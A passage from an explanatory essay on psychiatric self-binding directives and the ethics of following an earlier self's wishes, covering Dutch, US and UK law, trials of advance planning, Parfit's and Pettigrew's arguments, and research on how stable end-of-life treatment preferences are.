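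Someone then has to confirm that the crisis has begun. Relatives often notice first, because they have seen earlier episodes. One participant's sister phoned the clinical team to say things were going badly. The team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear she had been right. In the Netherlands, a court must also authorize compulsory care before it starts.

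If the court agrees, the hospital can admit the author and give the treatment the directive describes, even though the author now refuses it. Staff do not always follow the instructions. The chosen hospital may have no free bed, or ward staff may not know about the directive. A psychologist recalled a woman who had asked in her directive to be given medication as soon as she was admitted, but staff did not learn of it for a week. Another patient had asked for biperiden, a drug for the side effects of antipsychotics, instead of an antipsychotic. His doctors did not comply, probably because this would have breached professional standards, and he concluded that they were withholding it to save money.

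After recovery, the patient and the treatment team can compare what happened with the directive's instructions and revise them, a stage that dementia directives lack. One woman said she learned more each time she fell ill and could eventually name the drugs she liked and disliked. Several participants worried, however, that these reviews happen too rarely and that hospitals may be following instructions patients no longer agree with.

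### The argument for self-binding

Most laws allow compulsory treatment only once there is danger. Under the Dutch criteria described in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm to the patient or others, and that the proposed care is a proportionate last resort. A man in the early stages of mania may empty his savings account before he meets these criteria.

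A self-binding directive lets a person set an earlier threshold for intervention in their own case. One Dutch participant said she never becomes dangerous enough for a hospital to admit her under the ordinary rules, so without the directive nobody could step in. Early treatment may also shorten the episode. A psychologist reported that one patient could take twice as long to recover if medication started late.

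Supporters also argue that the directive serves the autonomy of the person who writes it. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles on self-binding, of which 38 gave this as a reason for it and 26 gave diminished autonomy as a reason against it.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the two sides have different ideas of autonomy. In the first sense, people are autonomous when they act on their long-term plans and considered judgments, and in the second, when they can do what they want at the time. A hospital that treats a man over his objection, because he asked it to in advance, promotes his autonomy in the first sense and reduces it in the second. Dworkin's integrity view is close to the first sense, and Shiffrin's emphasis on controlling one's own experiences is close to the second.

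The reviewers think that people considering a directive should ask which kind of autonomy matters more to them. That is a sensible question, and a good reason to let people sign if they wish. But it does not fully answer the critics, because people answer it while they are well, and in a crisis they may care far more about being free to leave.

Even people who doubt that the earlier self has special authority can accept a more modest argument for these directives. Many of these patients will face compulsory treatment at some point whether or not they sign a directive, and signing one at least lets them choose the hospital and the drug. One participant said that she felt "less small" with a plan of her own than under a measure the institution had imposed.

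### Why people with bipolar disorder endorse or reject it

In 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent an online survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, and 90 (10%) did not. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the explanations that 565 of these respondents gave. Of this smaller group, 463 endorsed self-binding, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected it.

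Most endorsers (411, or 89%) explained their support by saying that illness distorts their thinking. They tended to describe a definite switch rather than a gradual decline. One wrote that they want to die only when depressed, and that it would be unfair if, while depressed, they could cancel a plan to persist with treatment. Only 58 endorsers mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time or reducing risk.

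Among the 65 who rejected self-binding, 33 had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Twenty-six said that their thinking in a crisis is still valid, and the same number objected that overriding them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote, claiming a right to make bad decisions. Another respondent found mania enjoyable and productive, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

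The respondent who enjoys mania has a good reason not to sign a directive, but that doesn't justify stopping other people from signing one. Self-binding makes most sense for people who, when well, feel that what they want during an episode is not really their own. Someone who values their manic periods even when well doesn't have this conflict, so a directive would not resolve it for them.

The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, including carers, and people interested in planning ahead were more likely to reply. The question first told respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It then asked whether others should respect a care plan that the person who wrote it no longer agrees with during an episode, but it didn't mention forced treatment. Since many people with bipolar disorder would use a directive to refuse medication, some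 supporters may have wanted hospitals to honor a refusal.

Still, some of the support comes from people who have experienced coercion. Of those who endorsed self-binding, 36% had been formally detained, compared with 25% of those who rejected it.

### Pressure and mistakes

A person may sign a directive because someone else wants them to. In Stephenson and colleagues' review, 13 articles raised the concern that others could use these directives to push people into accepting treatment. A patient who hopes to go home soon might agree to whatever his psychiatrist suggests, and a husband might sign because his wife has threatened to leave. One respondent who rejected self-binding in Gergel and colleagues' study described a "very controlling" family and found the thought of a permanent commitment daunting.

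An independent assessment of capacity offers limited protection, because a person can understand a document fully and still sign it under pressure. It may help to involve several people who can check one another. A Dutch psychologist, describing a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one, thought that the partner and the professionals shared a responsibility to watch each other's influence on what the patient wrote. But if the family and the clinic both want the patient to accept treatment, she may need an advocate who is independent of both.

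A hospital might also enforce a directive against someone who has not lost capacity. Eighteen of the 50 articles discussed how difficult it is to assess capacity, when the person signs the document or when others invoke it. The risk is greater with self-binding than with ordinary compulsory care. The main benefit of self-binding is early treatment, and early in an episode it is hardest to tell whether the person is ill or just in a good mood.

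Tania Gergel and Gareth Owen have proposed that people list in their directives their own signs of losing capacity. A woman might write that she has lost capacity when she stops sleeping and starts to believe that her neighbors are sending her messages. Clinicians can then check for specific signs rather than rely on a general impression, and they can use knowledge that perhaps only she has. They still need to use judgment, because she might also stop sleeping for another reason, such as having a new baby.

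Clinicians can also miss a crisis that has already started, as the Dutch team did when it dismissed the sister's warning. Requiring near certainty before anyone acts will protect some people from wrongful detention, but it will also prevent others from getting the early help they signed a directive to receive.

### The objection from disability rights

According to Gergel and colleagues, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants governments to abolish both involuntary treatment and assessments of mental capacity. The committee considers mental capacity a flawed concept that depends on its social and political context, and it thinks that denying people legal capacity because their decision-making is impaired is discriminatory. It also supports a right to plan ahead.

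These positions are hard to combine for self-binding. If nobody may treat a person's decisions as impaired, her refusal today has the same standing as anyone else's, and her earlier request cannot override it. Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with bipolar disorder experience their decision-making as impaired and want to plan for it. For these people, a directive is a way to exercise legal capacity.

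The reply is effective against the claim that others always impose self-binding on people with mental illness, but less effective against the complaint about discrimination, which concerns how the law treats different groups. Louisiana, for example, requires a clinician to certify a person's capacity before the person makes a directive about mental health treatment, but not before one about physical health. A patient with schizophrenia could reasonably ask why she has to prove her capacity when a patient with cancer does not.

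Some critics might add that people choose self-binding only because the alternative is compulsory treatment on worse terms. That is true of some people who write directives, perhaps including the woman who felt less small with her own plan. But many of the survey respondents who endorsed self-binding seemed to want the intervention itself, and abolishing involuntary treatment would take that option away from them.

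### Objecting with capacity intact

Writers on self-binding often fail to say whether a directive applies to a person who still has capacity. Stephenson and colleagues therefore distinguish capacity-sensitive directives, which override a refusal only if the person has lost capacity, from capacity-insensitive directives, which override a refusal even if the person still has capacity.

The second kind is much harder to justify because it would allow a hospital to detain someone who understands the treatment, remembers signing the directive and has decided against it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that proponents of Ulysses contracts usually intend them to be enforced when the patient is most likely still legally competent. Like Mr Justice Munby, some critics compare such a contract to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill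 thought invalid because the person uses their freedom to give it up.

Defenders of directives that bind people regardless of capacity can appeal to weakness of will. A man who knows he will be tempted to stop his medication when he starts to feel well may want protection from that choice, even though he will be competent when he makes it. People often protect themselves in similar ways, for example by asking a friend to keep their cigarettes. But the friend normally has to return the cigarettes if they demand them back. Dworkin likewise thought that a competent Jehovah's Witness who yields to temptation and asks for a blood transfusion should receive it.

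Most respondents to Gergel and colleagues' survey seemed to assume that others would enforce a directive only after the person's decision-making had broken down, so their support does not extend to directives that apply regardless of the person's mental capacity.

A directive that takes effect only when its author loses capacity cannot always provide early treatment, which is supposed to be its main advantage. It still helps people who lose capacity well before they become dangerous. If the law otherwise requires a risk of serious harm before a hospital can intervene, the directive lets the hospital act before such a person gets that much worse. For someone who loses capacity and becomes dangerous at about the same time, the directive adds little to the ordinary power to detain, apart from instructions about how to use it. It also cannot authorize treatment over a person's objection while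 they still have capacity, even if they need treatment then.

### What the law allows

Dutch law gives self-binding directives legal force, but few people have one. The current rules come from the Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care, which took effect in January 2020. Van Melle and colleagues attribute the low uptake partly to clinicians' lack of knowledge and partly to the court procedure. Authorization can take more than four weeks, but a patient can deteriorate within days. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, yet authorization still took longer than the three-day target.

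Some of the same researchers have proposed a faster route. The treating psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts would apply together to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. This keeps an independent check, though the judge would have little time to test whether the patient has lost capacity.

According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Dutch patients have been able to make binding advance refusals since 1995, for mental as well as physical conditions. But if a person's mental illness creates a risk of serious harm, and they meet the criteria for compulsory care, clinicians can treat them despite the refusal. Psychiatric patients can therefore authorize treatment over their own later objection but cannot reliably refuse it in advance. If self-binding is justified by respect for the earlier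 decision, it is difficult to see why consent should get more of that respect than refusal. Protecting other people could explain part of the difference, but not why a refusal can be overridden when the only person at risk is the one who made it.

American states vary in how easily a directive binds its author. Washington binds authors during incapacity unless they opt out, whereas the 2023 uniform act binds only those who add a Ulysses clause. The uniform act's default seems better, because someone who adds a clause has probably thought about being overruled, while someone who signs a standard form may never have noticed that this could happen.

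England and Wales are introducing a weaker instrument, the advance choice document, under the Mental Health Act 2025. A person writes it while they have capacity, recording how they would like others to care for them. Section 44 requires NHS England and the regional bodies that plan health services to make information about these documents available. They must also help people create them, but only those people they consider appropriate. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) points out that this falls short of the statutory right that a parliamentary committee had recommended.

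Clinicians will have to consider the document when they provide treatment, and NHS Providers expects they will need to give a reason if they decide not to follow it. Because the duty is only to consider the document, a request for early detention would not by itself authorize anyone to detain its author. It could still persuade a hesitant psychiatrist who already has the power to do so.

These provisions did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent. A few unrelated parts came into force in February 2026, including changes for patients conditionally discharged from hospital. Two more sections followed on April 6 (Mental Health Law Online, *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*, 2026), but neither concerns advance choice documents. In July 2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* still included no timetable for the remaining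 changes. That month, Dalley, Woods and Crackett expected the government to phase in the Act over ten years (*Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*).

### What the trials tested

Researchers have run several randomized trials of advance planning in psychiatry, mostly to see whether it reduces compulsory admissions. Some tested joint crisis plans, which a patient and a member of the treatment team write and sign together. The plans do not commit the patient to involuntary treatment. Henderson and colleagues published a trial with 160 people in 2004, and in 2013 Thornicroft and colleagues published CRIMSON, a larger trial for people with psychosis.

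A 2019 meta-analysis by Molyneaux and colleagues pooled the five most robust trials of advance statements and crisis plans. It estimated that these documents cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25% compared with usual care. It reached no firm conclusion about patients' relationships with clinicians or about psychiatric outcomes.

Results may differ between trials because different people take part in the planning. In the meta-analysis, plans made with help from health professionals did at least as well as the overall average, while trials in which researchers or patient advocates helped had weaker results. Stephenson and colleagues cite CRIMSON to support the point that clinicians' lack of enthusiasm is a key barrier. A joint crisis plan needs one clinician to negotiate it and others to look it up in an emergency, so the same form can work in one service but not in another.

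In a French trial, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues offered patients help with writing a directive from peer workers, people with personal experience of mental illness whom the study had trained and employed (*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, 2022). The researchers chose peer workers partly because they seemed less likely than clinicians to exert undue influence. The trial recruited adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder from seven centers in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. All had capacity when they enrolled and had been through a compulsory admission in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned 196 of them to receive a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker. The other 198 had usual care and were free to write a directive on their own.

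| Over 12 months | Peer-worker group (196) | Control group (198) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 107 (54.6%) | 14 (7.1%) |
| Used a directive in a crisis | 29 (14.8%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Had a compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 70 (35.7%) | 79 (39.9%) |

The difference in compulsory admissions was 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 22. The peer-worker group also reported somewhat fewer symptoms and scored higher on empowerment and recovery. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall admissions, quality of life or the quality of their relationships with clinicians.

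Tinland and colleagues suggest that directives make people more willing to enter the hospital voluntarily, and their figures fit this explanation. In the peer-worker group, 17 of the 70 people admitted to the hospital had only voluntary admissions, whereas everyone admitted in the control group had at least one compulsory admission.

The psychiatrists treating the participants knew who was in which group, which could have affected their decisions about compulsion. The admission figures came from hospital records and covered every participant, but about a third missed the final interview, so the findings on symptoms and recovery are less reliable.

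It is also unclear how much the documents contributed. Only 29 people in the peer-worker group used a directive in a crisis, and clinicians followed it in 22 cases. Some of the benefit may have come from spending several hours with a sympathetic person who had been through something similar. Desvignes, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Peer workers as facilitators of psychiatric advance directives*, acknowledge that the trial could not separate the effect of the peer workers from that of the rest of the program. They found higher recovery scores among participants who had written a directive with a peer worker's support than among those who had written one without it. But participants had chosen whether to accept the support, and those who accepted it may have differed in other ways.

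These trials tested planning and support, and counted fewer compulsory admissions as success. They did not test whether it is right to override a person's objection. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the purpose of a self-binding directive is to request admission. If a woman asks for early detention, and the hospital detains her early and spares her months of illness, her admission would still count as a failure in a trial of this kind.

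A better trial of self-binding would follow people whose directives hospitals had enforced over their objections. Researchers could measure how long the episodes lasted, ask people some months after they recovered whether they were glad the directive had been enforced, and record how many kept the self-binding clause when they next revised the document. If most removed the clause, that would be strong evidence that they had misjudged what they wanted. A high rate of keeping it would support the practice for people like them, but would not answer the objection that they had a right to be heard when they objected in the hospital.

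## When the later self is changed but still competent

The busy father who resolves after a heart attack to put his children first is still competent, so he can cancel any directive he signed before it. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to choose between his earlier and later selves, as Margo's doctors would have to.

The main arguments for following Margo's directive don't apply to the father either. Dworkin's argument from autonomy depends on her having lost an ability that he has kept. Davis favors whichever self could compare both wishes, and both the father's earlier and later selves could do that.

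The earlier self may still have a moral claim on people who made her a promise, or on the later self. Suppose a woman makes her husband promise never to let doctors put her on a ventilator, even if she asks for one. Ten years later she is ill but thinking clearly, and she asks for one. The doctors will follow her wishes, whatever her husband promised. He still has to decide whether to support her or argue with her, and whether supporting her would betray her earlier self.

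### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit invented the best-known case of this kind, which appears in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) and *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks her to revoke the document as "only his corrupted later self." In middle age he loses his ideals, asks her to revoke the document, and says that he releases her from her promise.

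Ordinarily, a person who has been promised something can release the one who made the promise. If a woman promises to drive a friend to the airport and he tells her not to bother, she no longer has to go. Parfit thinks most people believe this about any promise, whatever its content, provided that the recipient is of sound mind. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

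Someone who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, and later begs for one, may be unable to release the friend. Parfit attributes this to addiction clouding the smoker's judgment, but the Russian's judgment is clear. If the wife shares the usual view of promises and still believes that he cannot release her, she must think that he is in some sense not the man she promised. Parfit's view of psychological continuity allows her to regard the young man as an earlier self who has gone, and her promise to him as similar to a promise to someone who has died, from which nobody can now release her.

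Parfit says that she might plausibly see her situation this way, and that this view partly reflects whom she loves. He does not argue that she must refuse. In the 1973 version he adds that his view of identity makes such claims more plausible without entailing them.

### Whether the older man can release his wife

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the two selves are distinct enough to stop the older man from releasing his wife from her promise, they are also distinct enough to stop the younger man from giving away his land. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only themselves by a promise. So the young socialist was giving away another man's inheritance if the older landowner is someone else, and the landowner can release his wife if they are the same man.

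A defender of Parfit could reply that people often make choices that leave others with less, as when a father spends money his children hoped to inherit. But the father owns the money, whereas the young Russian did not yet own the land, and the man who would come to own it objects.

Beck also points out that the older man has kept many of his memories, character traits and projects. The wife made her promise to her husband and not only to the socialist in him, so he should keep some power to release her. About twenty years have probably changed her as well, which weakens her commitment. If she too is a new self, she never made the promise or her marriage vows.

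Some of the case's appeal may also come from its politics. Suppose the young man despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them land. In middle age he becomes kinder and asks her to let him do it. He has changed just as much and foresaw the change just as clearly, but few people would think she should hold him to his earlier wish. In Parfit's version, readers probably sympathize with the peasants and think the older man has become worse. Neither reaction shows that an earlier self has authority over a later one.

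The young man may still have some claim on his wife. He relied on her promise, and he might have taken other precautions if she had refused. This gives her a reason to remind her husband what he asked of her and why, and to be slow to agree, even if she concludes that the decision is now his. The husband of the woman who wants a ventilator has a similar reason to remind her of her old wish. He has much less reason to hold her to it, because the wish concerns her own body and survival.

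It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each successive self or to the whole person, a question that *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) raises but does not resolve. If it belongs to each self, the young Russian reduces his later self's autonomy by removing an option. If it belongs to the whole person, he may be directing a single life in a way he would largely endorse. This second description fits him poorly, since his later self opposes the arrangement for the rest of his life.

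### Wishes that lapse and wishes that do not

Some old wishes lapse when a person stops having them, because they depended on her still having them later. Someone who wants dessert tonight usually wants it only if she still feels like it after dinner. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence, and gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises. Many desires are like this because people expect to enjoy satisfying them, and would not enjoy it if they no longer had the desire.

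Other desires are unconditional. Parfit imagines a stranger on a train telling him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. He wants her to succeed even if he stops caring. Similarly, someone who wants to keep a promise to a dead friend wants to keep it even if he later stops feeling like it.

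Some old instructions no longer apply once a person's values change, because they were conditional on those values. A man might refuse a feeding tube in advance only because he hates depending on other people, and mean the refusal to apply only if he still hates it. If he later stops minding, giving him the tube doesn't go against his earlier wish. But the young Russian's wish is unconditional, because he asks his wife to carry it out even if he changes his mind.

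A wish may stop counting once a person has lost it, even if it was unconditional. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. If unconditional desires still counted after they were lost, he would have a strong reason to write poems he no longer wanted to write. Parfit thinks most people would find this hard to believe.

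An old wish is weaker still if the person has rejected the ideal behind it. Parfit thinks people can rationally ignore such a wish, except where they regard their change of mind as a corruption. In that case they still hold their old belief, even if they care less about it. If the older Russian says that he was right at twenty-five but has grown fond of the money, his wife has a reason to refuse him. She has less reason if he now thinks, after looking into it, that the gift would leave the peasants worse off.

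The man should probably keep the promise to his dead friend even if he has stopped wanting to, because he owes it to his friend, whose claim never depended on his desires. The promise therefore doesn't show that unconditional wishes survive a change of mind. If he had resolved at twenty, just as unconditionally, to learn Greek and had lost interest by fifty, he would wrong nobody by giving it up. Old wishes seem to bind a competent person mainly when someone else has a claim on them.

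Sometimes a person only seems to have changed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them, so he should not call one. Brenda is also an atheist, but she converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. A car accident then leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks she may call one, because her values have changed.

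A friend deciding whether to argue with Bill could use this distinction, but it would be a dangerous rule for a hospital because staff could dismiss almost any frightened patient's request as temptation. Dworkin would give blood to the competent Jehovah's Witness who yields to temptation, and the same reasoning would let Bill have his priest.

### What a person can know about a changed life

The later self may also know something that the earlier self could not have known. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about experiences that people cannot understand until they have had them, such as trying durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Other people can say that it smells like dead rats, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that such reports cannot convey what durian is like or how much a particular person will value it. This makes trying durian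 epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes someone's core preferences or values, as becoming a parent often does. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both epistemically and personally transformative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example.

Paul (2019) imagines Dracula inviting the reader to become a vampire. The reader can learn as much beforehand as any human can, but still won't know what being a vampire is like. Paul asks how anyone could make a "rational, authentically informed choice" about this. Illness and disability raise the same problem, though people rarely choose them. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that transformative experiences can come from affliction and dependence, and can build up over a long time.

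A healthy woman of thirty might write that she would rather die than live paralyzed from the neck down. If Paul is right, she does not know what the life she is refusing would be like. That alone cannot make her instruction worthless, because surgeons accept consent to leg amputations from patients who do not know what living with one leg is like. Her ignorance is a reason to ask her again once she has some experience of paralysis, which doctors can do if she still has capacity.

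She could also learn from other people. Pettigrew argues that someone who doesn't know how she would value a new life can estimate the probabilities from evidence about how it has affected others. Paul objects that this would make her defer to other people's values, and so alienate her from her own choice. That is a real problem for someone deciding whether to become a parent. It seems a smaller one for the woman writing about paralysis, because her dread is also partly a guess about how she would feel.

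Now suppose she has been paralyzed for some years and is glad to be alive. She remembers walking and knows what paralysis is like, so she can describe the two lives better than her earlier self could. But she is not clearly a better judge of which life is worth living, because the experience that informed her may also have changed her standards. Asking which values she would prefer to have may not help, because, as Pettigrew notes, those preferences often change too.

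The change itself could also have caused her gladness, just as a drug could make people grateful for having taken it. Pettigrew imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, but the government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child and is glad the government intervened, though its methods still seem incompatible with his autonomy.

His approval does not excuse the government, but it would also be wrong to take the child away because his earlier self never wanted one. Similarly, the paralyzed woman's gladness may not prove that her earlier self was mistaken, but others do not need that proof to respect her wish to live, because she is competent and the life at stake is hers.

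### Pettigrew's proposal to weigh past, present and future selves

If neither self has full authority, a person could give each of them some influence. Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. When the present self has to decide, it scores each option by the values of each self, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With two selves and a certain outcome, the formula is:

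Value of an option = (earlier self's weight × earlier self's score) + (later self's weight × later self's score)

The weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person repeats the calculation for each possible outcome, multiplies each result by that outcome's probability, and adds the products. The probabilities come from the present self's beliefs.

Suppose the older Russian uses this method to decide whether to let the gift of land go ahead. Both selves score keeping the land at 0. The younger self scores the gift at +10 and the older self scores it at −6. If the older man gives his younger self a weight of 0.3 and himself 0.7, the gift is worth 3 − 4.2 = −1.2, so he should try to keep the land. Other weights give different results:

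| Younger self's weight | Older self's weight | Value of the gift | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −4.4 | Keep the land |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.2 | Keep the land |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 | Give it away |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +5.2 | Give it away |

The result also depends on whether the two selves' scores use the same scale. If the older man's −6 should be −12 on his younger self's scale, the gift scores −1 even with equal weights. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to how such comparisons might work. Even a reliable answer would settle only whether the older man should ask for the land back. His wife would still have to decide whether her promise allows her to agree.

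Some philosophers would give past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practice, and studied so she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier work has helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she should give some weight to what her past selves wanted. He compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go to university.

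However, Pettigrew does not count an act as a sacrifice if the person did it to get something in return. Otherwise people could do others favors to put them under an obligation, which he calls moral blackmail. Blandine therefore owes something to her past selves if they studied to give her good options, but not if they studied to make sure she became a musician. This rule gives little support to people who try to control their later selves. The young Russian, for example, was not trying to benefit the older man.

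Pettigrew also imagines a group in which only one member at a time can make decisions, and the members take turns. Whoever is deciding should consider what the others want, and Pettigrew suggests that a person's successive selves are in a similar position. The comparison is more persuasive for future selves than for past ones, because the other members of the group will have to live with the decision and a past self will not.

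### Objections to any choice of weights

Giving a person's past, present and future selves equal weight can favor abandoning one's values, even though it looks fair. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. Her past and present selves both score police work at 2, but the job would change her values until her future self scored it at 18. All three selves score conservation at 6. With equal weights, police work averages about 7.3, so she should join the police and come to value the conformity she now dislikes. By the same reasoning, someone in an oppressive society might do best by learning to approve of oppression. Pettigrew rejects equal weights partly for this reason. With these numbers, Aneri should join the police only if her future self's weight is more than a quarter.

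She could instead give most weight to her present self, but which self is present changes over time. If the young Russian and the older man each give their present self a weight of 0.7, the gift is worth +5.2 by the young man's calculation and −1.2 by the older man's, so they disagree even though both have applied the method correctly.

Some economists think such reversals are irrational because a person can lose money on them and gain nothing. For instance, someone might pay in the morning to exchange a free ticket to *In the Heights* for one to *Hamilton*, then pay again in the afternoon to switch back. Pettigrew denies that this makes the person irrational, because no other set of preferences would lead to better choices in every situation. He may be right, but his method can't settle a dispute between two selves who each favor themselves.

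Averaging also treats people's ideals as if they were tastes. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value wealth and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those future values are worthless, it would be irrational for him to weigh them equally with his present ones. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how people set their weights, so he can let the young man give his future values very little weight. But then the young man's present ideals decide the result, and the calculation adds little.

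Pettigrew suggests that people could give more weight to selves whose values are close to their present ones. His example is Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity but expects that, once retired, he will want his children to have the money. If the retired Fernando's weight were fixed, a strong enough objection from him would always outweigh what Fernando wants now. Under Pettigrew's suggestion, a stronger objection means the two selves' values are further apart, so the retired Fernando gets less weight. Pettigrew considers this an advantage, and for a modest gift to charity it may be. But if a patient used the same rule to decide whether to commit herself to a future treatment, then the more strongly she came to oppose the treatment, the less weight her objection would get.

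## How often stated treatment preferences shift

Someone might sign a living will at sixty, later change her mind about treatment without updating the document, and lose decision-making capacity at eighty. Even Dworkin's argument would not support following the living will in that case, because he thought a later competent decision cancels an earlier one. The authority of an old directive therefore depends partly on how often people change their minds about treatment while they can still decide.

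### How researchers measure a change

Researchers usually ask the same people the same questions about treatment at least twice and compare the answers. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 40 studies, the earliest from 1994, on how and why people over 60 change their wishes about care near death. One of the 40 was also a review, and 26 of the other 39 followed people over time and collected numerical data. Just over half of the preferences measured concerned particular treatments.

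Some studies use hypothetical scenarios. In one, which NEJM Clinician summarizes, 818 physicians were asked in 1999, and again three years later, what treatment they would want after "irreversible brain damage" that left them unable to recognize people. In Granada, Spain, researchers described six kinds of illness to 85 people aged 65 or over and asked whether they would accept treatment for each. According to *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% had not changed their preferences 18 months later. Becoming sicker and losing a relative affected people's answers, but age, sex and time in the hospital did not.

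Other studies ask patients about an illness they already have. *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) followed 104 Americans whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. The researchers asked whether they would prefer treatment that extended life as much as possible, even if it meant more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if it meant a shorter life. At the start, 55 chose longer life and 49 chose comfort. A month later, 84 patients (81%) gave the same answer. Nine had switched in one direction and 11 in the other, so the group totals barely changed even though 20 patients had changed their answers.

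The researchers interviewed patients up to three more times after the first interview, and 33 of them (32%) changed their answer at least once. Most recent work uses this measure, which counts a person's preferences as unstable if what they say they want changes at least once during a study. A patient who switches for good and one who wavers for an afternoon therefore both count as unstable. Jabbarian and colleagues also counted patients who dropped out as stable if they had not switched by then. Only 44 patients completed all three follow-ups, so the 32% figure would probably have been higher if everyone had stayed.

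### The two main reviews

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, a 2014 review by Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, was for years the standard reference on this question. The reviewers found 59 studies, of which 24 gave enough data to calculate the share of people, or of separate preferences, that stayed the same. That share was above 70% in 17 of the 24. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older adults without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people with more education and people who had done advance care planning, which means discussing future care with family and clinicians and recording what one wants.

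Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it, which is reassuring for living wills that refuse treatment. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, compared older Americans' answers in 2012 and 2018. Physician's Weekly reports that, among those who rejected life-prolonging treatment in 2012, 92% gave the same answer in 2018 for a scenario of severe disability and 86% for one of severe pain.

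Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients in total, in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. Eleven studies concerned advanced cancer, four heart failure and two kidney failure, and the rest covered several illnesses. In 10 of the 25 studies, including six of the 15 that the reviewers rated as good quality, more than half of the patients changed what they wanted at least once.

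Of those 10 studies, four asked about life-sustaining treatments, four about broad goals such as living longer or staying comfortable, and two about where patients wanted to die. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and preferences about life-sustaining treatments. In one trial, heart failure patients who changed their goals also tended to change their minds about having a mechanical heart pump.

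Some goals may be steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes a 24-week study of frail older people. Only 61% were consistent about how important it was to extend their lives, but at least 80% were consistent about each of five other goals, including comfort and independence. However, more than 80% rated comfort as important every time, which left little room for change. A doctor also can't decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator just from knowing that she wants to be comfortable.

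### Health, mood, prognosis and planning

Murali and colleagues also examined which patients changed their preferences. None of the studies that tested age or gender found that either mattered. Health did matter, but its effect varied between studies. In one, patients who had recently been in the hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients in poor condition were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution. In a third, such patients were less likely to change their preference at all.

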